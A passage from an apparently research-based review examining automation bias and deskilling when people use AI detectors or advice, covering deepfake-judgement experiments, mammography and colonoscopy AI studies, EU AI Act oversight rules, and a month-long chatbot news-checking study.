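People changed their answers more often when the images looked realistic (41% versus 34%) and when they had been unsure. The odds of changing were about 18% lower for each extra point of confidence. Younger people and those who felt positively about AI also changed their answers more often.

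Some of the deference to a detector that Farooq and de Vreese attribute to doubt may instead be due to people's initial mistakes. They chose Hive because it was right about every image in the experiment, but their analysis included people whose first answer already matched its verdict and who had no reason to change it. People recognised only 54% of the realistic AI images, compared with 67% of the less realistic ones, so more people had a mistake to correct when the images were realistic. Unsure people were probably wrong more often too. Because the verdicts were never wrong, the experiment also cannot show how often doubtful people accept bad ones.

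Experiments at Osaka University measured how far people moved towards advice, and compared its sources. They used text, not images. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. An old language model, GPT-2, had written the rest. Students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. The researchers calculated

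weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

On average, the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and other students' advice a weight of 0.33, although both sources were wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. This doesn't necessarily mean they relied on ChatGPT too much. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to give each a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students' bigger mistake was giving their peers' advice too little weight. Their average error fell by about 3 points with ChatGPT's advice and about 1.4 with their peers' advice. Fu and Hanaki attribute the difference to the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but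 that advice was only slightly better, so the students probably gained more from it mainly because they gave it more weight.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added advice from academic linguists. Students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and earlier students' 0.32. Yet the linguists, who were not paid for accuracy, were the least accurate source, with an average error of about 31 points. Students did not learn the right answers as they went along, so they had to judge the sources by reputation, as people who use an image detector often must.

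The Osaka students preferred ChatGPT's guidance to their peers', whereas the people judging faces for Pearson and colleagues treated AI and human guidance alike. The face experiment is closer to judging whether images are authentic. People may also feel more confident judging a face than a news article.

### Rejecting a correct accusation

Calling a picture fake can amount to accusing someone of deception, and people may be reluctant to do that based on an AI's verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, using written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents. Half of the accounts were deceptive. The 373 participants saw predictions from a fictitious lie detector and knew whether it was right 54% or 89% of the time.

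People followed the more accurate detector more. But they also moved further from its predictions as its confidence rose, especially when it predicted a lie. Their adjustments either made its performance worse or had no effect. The scale could partly explain why people moved further from confident predictions. It ran from −50 for a certain lie to 50 for a certain truth, so a prediction near one end left room to move only towards the middle. That would not explain why people moved further when the detector predicted a lie.

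Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations: people overestimate their own ability to detect lies, they normally assume that others are honest, and a false accusation has a social cost. The last two could apply to a news editor deciding whether to reject an eyewitness's photograph, but much less to a moderator looking at an anonymous account. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people could overrule or adjust the verdicts of a lie detector that was 69% accurate, and the combined judgements were no better than chance.

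### Radiologists and doctors with wrong advice

Nearly all the participants in studies so far were students or members of the public. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of deepfake videos, still calls for controlled experiments on whether detector output improves human judgement. The best evidence on professionals with the skill to weigh their own judgement against an AI verdict comes from medicine.

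In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

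| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so an employer couldn't have told from those cases alone which radiologists could work without help. When the suggestions were wrong, experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, which can't be checked because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions.

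A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), fills that gap and deals with real AI errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly flagged.

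The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the software missed when working without AI, but only 39% when working with it. A moderator risks the same error of omission when a detector passes as genuine nearly every fake that has been through social media. Readers did better with AI on the software's false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those cases, compared with 21% without it.

Both changes mean that readers called fewer cases suspicious when they had the AI. The usual formulas, applied to the medians, give a rise in c from about −0.68 to 0, which is a large move towards answering "normal", and a fall in d′ of about 0.3. Much of the drop in cancers found could therefore come from that move towards "normal". The calculation is rough because it combines cases that the researchers picked because the software got them wrong. All the readers also worked without the AI first, so something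 else may have changed between the sessions.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they came to rest slightly less often when the AI missed a cancer, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less hard when the AI failed to mark the right place. AI can also direct attention usefully. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. Attention to the marked areas presumably leaves less for the others, so the overall effect depends on how often the marks are in the right place.

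Hall also quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced readers who are used to good AI may not notice when a software update changes its performance. Users of image detectors may also fail to notice a change in performance when a new image generator appears, even if the detector itself stays the same.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects people from bad advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got the original recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

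Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so.

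Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the drop. But the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The written cases test reasoning more than vision, so they are more like judging whether a story about a picture makes sense than noticing that a face looks odd.

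### When a human check improves on the detector

How much a reviewer adds depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of images that the detector gets right, *r* the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer overrides, and *s* the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer overrides. If the only possible answers are "real" and "fake", overriding a wrong verdict always gives the right answer, so

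joint accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the correct verdicts the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors the reviewer fixes. Checking raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than a·s, that is, if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. The table assumes a reviewer who overrides 5% of correct verdicts (s = 0.05).

| Detector's accuracy | Joint accuracy if r = 0.40 | Joint accuracy if r = 0.10 | r needed to break even |
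|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 69.5% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 92.25% | 90.75% | 0.95 |

A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors greatly improves the results of a detector with 70% accuracy but worsens those of one with 95% accuracy. The better detector gives 19 correct verdicts for every wrong one, so even if the reviewer rarely overrides a correct verdict, those mistakes outnumber the errors they fix. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, even the weaker detector is slightly more accurate alone.

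These numbers also show how a loss of skill would affect accuracy. Spotting a wrong verdict is itself a detection task, with *r* as the hit rate and *s* as the false-alarm rate. An *r* of 0.40 with an *s* of 0.05 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.39, a little above what untrained people achieve on everyday scenes. An *r* of 0.10 with the same *s* corresponds to about 0.36, close to what people managed on fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If a reviewer's d′ fell from 1.39 to 0.36, a check that had added 8.5 points to the weaker detector's accuracy would instead subtract half a point. The effect would be the same if d′ fell because the fakes had improved.

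In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, people with AI guidance overrode about 55% of the wrong verdicts and 24% of the right ones. At those rates, people would improve on a detector's accuracy only if it was below about 70%, and they would reduce 90% accuracy to 74%. In practice, people who saw that a detector was usually right would probably override both its wrong and its right verdicts less often.

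In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the radiologists' scores for right and wrong suggestions in the same proportion gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group did better than someone who accepted every suggestion would have, and the difference was small.

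Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people who see an AI's verdict judge better than the AI alone. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people using a simulated facial recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overruled its correct answers and failed to correct its mistakes. Fu and Hanaki cite a deepfake video experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022), in which people who saw a model's prediction did better than both unaided people and the model.

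The accuracy in the formula is the detector's accuracy on the images the person checks. The hypothetical detector from the start flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine photographs. When 1% of images are fake, it is right about 95% of the time overall, but only about 15% of the images it flags are fake. Out of 10,000 images, a reviewer with *r* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.05 who checked only the 585 flagged ones would correctly clear 198 genuine photographs and wrongly clear four or five fakes, raising overall accuracy to about 97%.

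If the same reviewer also checked the 9,415 unflagged images, they would catch four of the ten fakes among them and wrongly reject about 470 genuine photographs. Accuracy would fall to about 92%. The extra check would be worthwhile only if missing a fake did more than about 118 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine photograph. The railway controllers in Lancaster may have faced a difference that large.

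### What EU law asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

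Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong verdicts an overseer must catch. An overseer could be fully aware of automation bias and still have an *r* of 0.10. Awareness alone is probably a weak safeguard, since the flawed advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had studied how to evaluate AI output critically.

Whether the article covers a detector depends on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, which could cover a detector that police use to decide whether a video is genuine. The list could also cover detectors that immigration officials use to assess evidence in asylum or visa applications, or that help a court establish facts. The European Commission's 2021 draft explicitly listed police detection of deepfakes, but the final text does not, so coverage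 depends on how authorities interpret the broader wording. A provider may also be exempt from the requirements if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Detectors that newsrooms and social media platforms use to check ordinary posts are generally outside the list.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the article does not yet bind providers of such detectors in late 2026.

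## Whether clinicians' unaided detection declines after AI use

Doctors who follow wrong AI advice may not have lost any skill, so a study of deskilling has to test them without AI after they have used it for a while. Colonoscopy is the closest well-measured case to checking images. A doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back while watching a monitor for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection software analyses the same video and draws a green box around anything suspicious as it appears. The doctor then decides whether it is worth removing.

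Skill matters here because doctors often miss adenomas, about 26% of them in a single examination according to an estimate cited by Orzeszko and colleagues. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Many clinics already record ADRs because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and a study of deskilling needs these records.

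### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Afterwards, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did about half of their procedures without it.

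In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). On days with AI, the doctors found one in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3%.

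In the second period, the detection rate was therefore about 3 percentage points lower without the software than with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The case for deskilling depends on the comparison with the first period, which is hard to interpret because even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had previously without it. The three percentages fit two explanations. The doctors may have lost some skill, with the software making up for about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without the software.

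*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats critics' objection to the deskilling account that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly. The first part is weak because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as the ADR did. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because counts vary more from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

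### What else changed that winter

The patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62) and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly cancel out, and adjusting for them barely changed the odds ratio. A bigger problem is that the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before AI and 40% after. Detection rates can vary greatly with the reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, reports sizeable polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer, but only 30% of those examined because of symptoms.

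Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been at lower risk than those seen promptly. It is unclear whether the doctors' workload also rose, because screening had stopped and Budzyń and colleagues do not report how many procedures the doctors performed in total. They also had no records of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

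The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. She doubts that the result applies to American doctors, who now have a target ADR of 35%, well above the 25.7% that the Polish doctors averaged without AI over the two periods.

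The fall varied widely between centres and between doctors. At the centre with the highest starting rate, the adenoma detection rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the centre with the lowest it went from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients, roughly two-thirds of the total shortfall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may be involved, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn by luck will tend to do worse in the winter. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at centres that had a bad autumn, and none of them improved. It helps explain which centres fell most, but is a much weaker explanation for the fall in the overall rate.

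Budzyń and colleagues argue that a gradual change in skill over time is unlikely to explain the result, because experienced doctors do not change much in a few months. That argument also makes deskilling less likely. The second period includes about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor, not counting an initial period the researchers excluded. It would be surprising if so little exposure had reduced the detection ability of doctors with decades of practice by a fifth, especially as they kept practising unaided on other days. The medical trainees who went a year without judging an elbow X-ray lost only about 8% relative to those who took regular tests.

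Doctors at similar centres without AI would have been a useful comparison over the same winter. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a tool to teams in a random order, so that the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it.

### Lost skill or a change in attention

The journal published three letters about the Polish study. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skill. If software reliably points out polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing parts of the bowel wall that are hard to see. They do not think this is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is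 absent or wrong.

Doctors could also become less careful about exposing the colon wall. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility after a trial at Stanford in which AI made no significant difference to detection (40.1% with it and 41.8% without), worrying that the software might give doctors false comfort. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so poorer exposure would hide adenomas from both the doctor and the AI. If the habit carried over to days without AI, the ADR would fall even if doctors could recognise adenomas as well as before. The Polish data cannot show whether exposure got better or worse.

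In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was running. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Both findings make overreliance plausible while the software is on, or when people believe it is. The Polish doctors presumably knew that no boxes would appear on days without AI, so overreliance could explain the fall in detection only if their habits persisted on those days.

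In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must determine whether the effect is real. They agree with the third letter, from Kyle Lam, that the possible influence of AI on less experienced doctors is important, and say that the evidence, including their own, is scarce.

### A Japanese hospital where detection held up

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, a hospital in Yokohama had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and spread patients evenly between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 examined with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, which is a running total of how far results depart from a target. A change in performance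 changes the slope of this total.

Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before the software was introduced improved at unaided detection over the three years, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Luck in the starting rates cannot easily explain the improvement, since it would have made the higher group's rates drop later.

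However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could explain the improvement. The doctors worked both with and without AI, and the study had no group that never used it, so they might have improved even more without the software. The study does provide evidence against a large and lasting fall in unaided detection at that hospital.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes the result as reassuring but notes that the study took place at one hospital, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team. The editorial also contrasts the result with the Polish study, where it says the decline occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Polish paper does not show this. All 19 doctors were experienced, and the researchers did not test whether the decline varied with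 experience. They tested only whether years of experience predicted the chance of finding an adenoma, and found no significant relationship. The declines were larger at the centres that had started with higher detection rates, so the two studies disagree most about good detectors, who got worse in Poland and better in Yokohama.

In February 2026 the journal published a more serious criticism. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that the Yokohama doctors had found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, more high-grade lesions and more cancers (31 versus 16) in the group without AI than in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to tiny, trivial ones.

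The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly (4.1% with AI and 4.7% without). The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would probably have found them without help. The researchers think it more likely that the patients examined without AI had more disease to begin with, in ways the matching did not capture.

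The reply gives high-grade adenomas as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without, but the counts are 72 and 79. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts would be 3.1% and 3.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The published percentages would make sense as shares of all growths found, a total that AI increases, though the reply does not label them that way. The cancer rates differ more clearly, at 0.7% of patients with AI and 1.3% without, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time.

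If the researchers are right about hidden differences between the patients, their main result is also less secure, because sicker patients would raise the detection rate without AI. If Henry and East are right, the harm occurred while the software was running. The doctors would then have performed poorly while using AI, like the breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked, but this would not mean that they had lost any skill.

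### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to look for learning and deskilling. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

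The less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for changes in their patients, the odds of finding one were almost the same after removal as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), so the higher final rate is not good evidence of a lasting gain. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant differences. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one.

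AI did not noticeably help the experienced doctors even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it and made little use of it. People who largely ignore a tool have no reason to lose skill through relying on it, so this group provides a weaker test of deskilling than one would expect from the number of colonoscopies.

The result for beginners is also ambiguous because they did the last-phase procedures an average of 17 months after the first-phase ones, and might have been expected to improve in that time. Their lack of improvement could mean that they had little left to learn or that AI had interfered with their learning. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

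Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternating might encourage a temporary habit of searching less thoroughly, which fades once doctors stop using AI. This fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the doctors in Yokohama also alternated, for three years, with no sign of a decline, so this explanation can't account for their results on its own. Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

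### Comparisons with doctors who did not use AI

Unlike the Polish study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group. It analysed about 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US veterans, which had equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with AI. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without the devices.

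| Group | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Dominitz and colleagues, facilities with AI | Adenomas | 50.7% | 54.9% | Not reported |
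| Dominitz and colleagues, facilities without AI | Adenomas | 51.8% | No AI | 51.1% |

Detection drifted little at the facilities without AI, where not much changed, so the 6-point fall in Poland is unlikely to be an ordinary background trend. It could still be due to the unusual circumstances of that winter. Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided groups had already lost some skill by using it. In the American study, the unaided group worked at separate facilities, and AI still had an advantage of about 5 points after accounting for the drift.

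Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on doctors' skill is still undetermined, because they did not measure unaided detection at the equipped facilities afterwards. They could have measured it by switching the devices off for a random sample of procedures. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that an accompanying editorial raised the concern that trainees in particular might rely on the software in a way that hides a lack of skill until the software is taken away.

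The only direct comparison of that kind found the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six young doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. Each had completed at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% versus 7.1%), and apparently spent about a minute longer on each withdrawal. In Trattner's terms, this is a positive epistemic transfer effect of about 5 percentage points relative to unaided practice, the opposite of never-skilling.

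Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. But the study had only six doctors, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance despite the 6,000 patients. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The trainees were not randomly assigned, their adenoma detection during training was not recorded, and they had different mentors, so the better group may have had more talent or better teachers.

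Radiology has much stronger evidence on how doctors perform with AI than on how they perform without it afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of doctors' diagnostic performance with AI, including their unaided performance after using it. The search found only one study with direct evidence on unaided performance after AI use, the Polish one. That count is too low, since the studies from Yokohama, Norway and Orzeszko's team had all appeared by then, but none of those is about radiology either. The largest radiology trial in the review randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. AI-supported reading found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but the trial does not show whether the radiologists' unaided detection got better or worse.

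### How far this applies to fake images

Moderators checking suspect videos and doctors watching colonoscopies both search moving images for subtle signs. Software may flag a sign before they notice it, but they are still responsible for what it misses. If alternating between assisted and unassisted work makes doctors search less thoroughly, it could plausibly do the same to moderators. However, the evidence for this effect in doctors comes from one disputed study, and the longer studies found no decline.

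Doctors have an advantage over many moderators in keeping their skill, because they can learn from a laboratory whether a growth they removed was an adenoma. This feedback is incomplete, since an adenoma the doctor never noticed does not go to the laboratory. The green box also shows trainees where to look, which a single score for a whole image does not, so the good results of Orzeszko's trainees may not carry over to people who see only such a score.

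AI also takes less practice away from doctors than from moderators whose detector removes most fakes before they see them. Doctors still see the entire bowel, including every adenoma the software marks, and the Polish and Japanese doctors did many procedures without the software. The moderators could therefore lose skill even if doctors do not.

A doctor who learned to recognise adenomas 20 years ago can still use that knowledge, because adenomas do not change to avoid detection. If the doctor's adenoma detection rate falls while patients and equipment stay similar, that is at least a reason to suspect that the doctor is doing worse. A fall in a moderator's detection rate is weaker evidence of lost skill, because new image generators can make old clues useless. Preserving an old skill is therefore less useful to a moderator than to a doctor.

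The ADR is also a cruder measure than researchers could use for images. It depends on how many patients have adenomas and on how well doctors expose the bowel wall, how readily they remove a doubtful growth, and how well they tell adenomas from harmless tissue. Only the last of these corresponds to d′, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors in these studies missed. With images, researchers can know which are fake and show the same set to people who have used a detector and people who have not. That would avoid the differences between patients that make the Polish result hard to interpret.

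## Whether people judge authenticity worse after using AI to verify

The most direct test of deskilling in authenticity judgement is a month-long experiment with news pictures and a chatbot. When people judged new items straight after using the chatbot, they were less accurate at the end of the month than at the start. This is limited evidence of deskilling, because accuracy fell less than half as much when the same people judged items before using the chatbot that day, and that smaller fall could have been due to chance. The experiment also had no group that did the same tasks without AI.

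### A month of checking news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 adults from the United States and Britain. They analysed results from the 67 who completed sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4 and passed the attention checks.

In each session, people first judged four news items alone. Each item was a picture with a headline, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes. People then discussed the same items with a chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

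The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with access to Google search, and the researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer. They had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong, so it was unusually reliable on the rest. People who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who began with a right one kept it in 99%.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The next table shows how accuracy without the chatbot changed between week 0 and week 4.

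| Unaided judgements | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| After using the chatbot, all new items | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |
| After using the chatbot, fakes only | about −26 points | about −37 to −15 |
| After using the chatbot, real items only | about −3 points | about −15 to +9 |

The first interval comes from the paper. The other three, and the separate changes for fakes and real items, are calculated from its published trends and test statistics.

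### Which fall measures lasting skill

The 6.8-point fall is the better measure of lasting skill because people took the first week 0 test before using the study's chatbot and the week 4 test about two weeks after last using it. The week 4 test is close to the delayed test Trattner recommends.

The 15.3-point fall is measured from just after people's first session with the chatbot to just after their third, so it doesn't show how their judgment compares with before the study. It also includes any temporary effect of having just used the chatbot, such as tiredness after up to 36 rounds of conversation. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependency or fatigue explains at least part of the steeper fall, and they infer that people partly recovered between sessions.

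That inference is shaky. The interval for the smaller fall extends to −15.3 points, so people may have had an equally large lasting decline, or none. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, but if their errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about ±12 points. The experiment therefore does not establish that any drop in performance from before to after using the chatbot grew over the month.

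After eight conversations with a highly reliable chatbot over the first two sessions, people were not noticeably better at judging new items when tested in the third session before using it again. This counts against a substantial improvement. It supports the claim in the paper's full title that the dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills" better than it supports the abstract's warning that AI may degrade people's abilities in the long term.

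Some press coverage overstates the decline. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that unaided performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". The drop from before the study was actually 6.8 points, which the article does not mention. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* is more careful, placing the decline immediately after AI use and explaining that people mainly got worse at spotting fakes.

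### What else could have lowered the scores

The study had no group that judged the same items without a chatbot, so participants might have got worse over the three sessions anyway, for example because they had lost interest by the third. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Trattner also says it limits what the decline can show about cause.

Other experiments give little reason to expect repetition alone to make people worse. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people gained about 5 points when they judged the same deepfake videos a second time after corrective feedback. Pavão found limited improvement over repeated attempts at judging AI images. But judging the same videos again after feedback is very different from judging new items at the end of a 40-minute session, so these experiments cannot replace the missing group.

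Tiredness would explain the fall only if it got worse from one session to the next, because people were presumably tired at the end of the first session too. It may have got worse, especially if people put in less effort once the chatbot was no longer new to them.

The items may also have differed in difficulty. According to the paper, the researchers distributed the 49 items across the three phases and showed people a random selection, but it is unclear whether each week had its own set. If it did, a harder set of fakes in week 4 would look like a loss of skill. The statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items.

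Each test also had only four items, so the 15.3-point fall amounts to about 0.6 fewer right answers per person, and the fall on fakes to about 0.5 fewer right answers out of two. If someone's true accuracy were 70%, chance alone would give their score a standard deviation of about 23 points on a four-item test, compared with about 7 points on a 40-item test. Averaging over 67 people reduces this noise, but the experiment provides little evidence about which individuals got worse.

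The analysis leaves out more than a third of the recruits, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. A change in who took the test cannot explain the fall, since the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. But people who stay in a study for a month may respond to a chatbot differently from people who leave.

### More missed fakes, but no clear rise in false alarms

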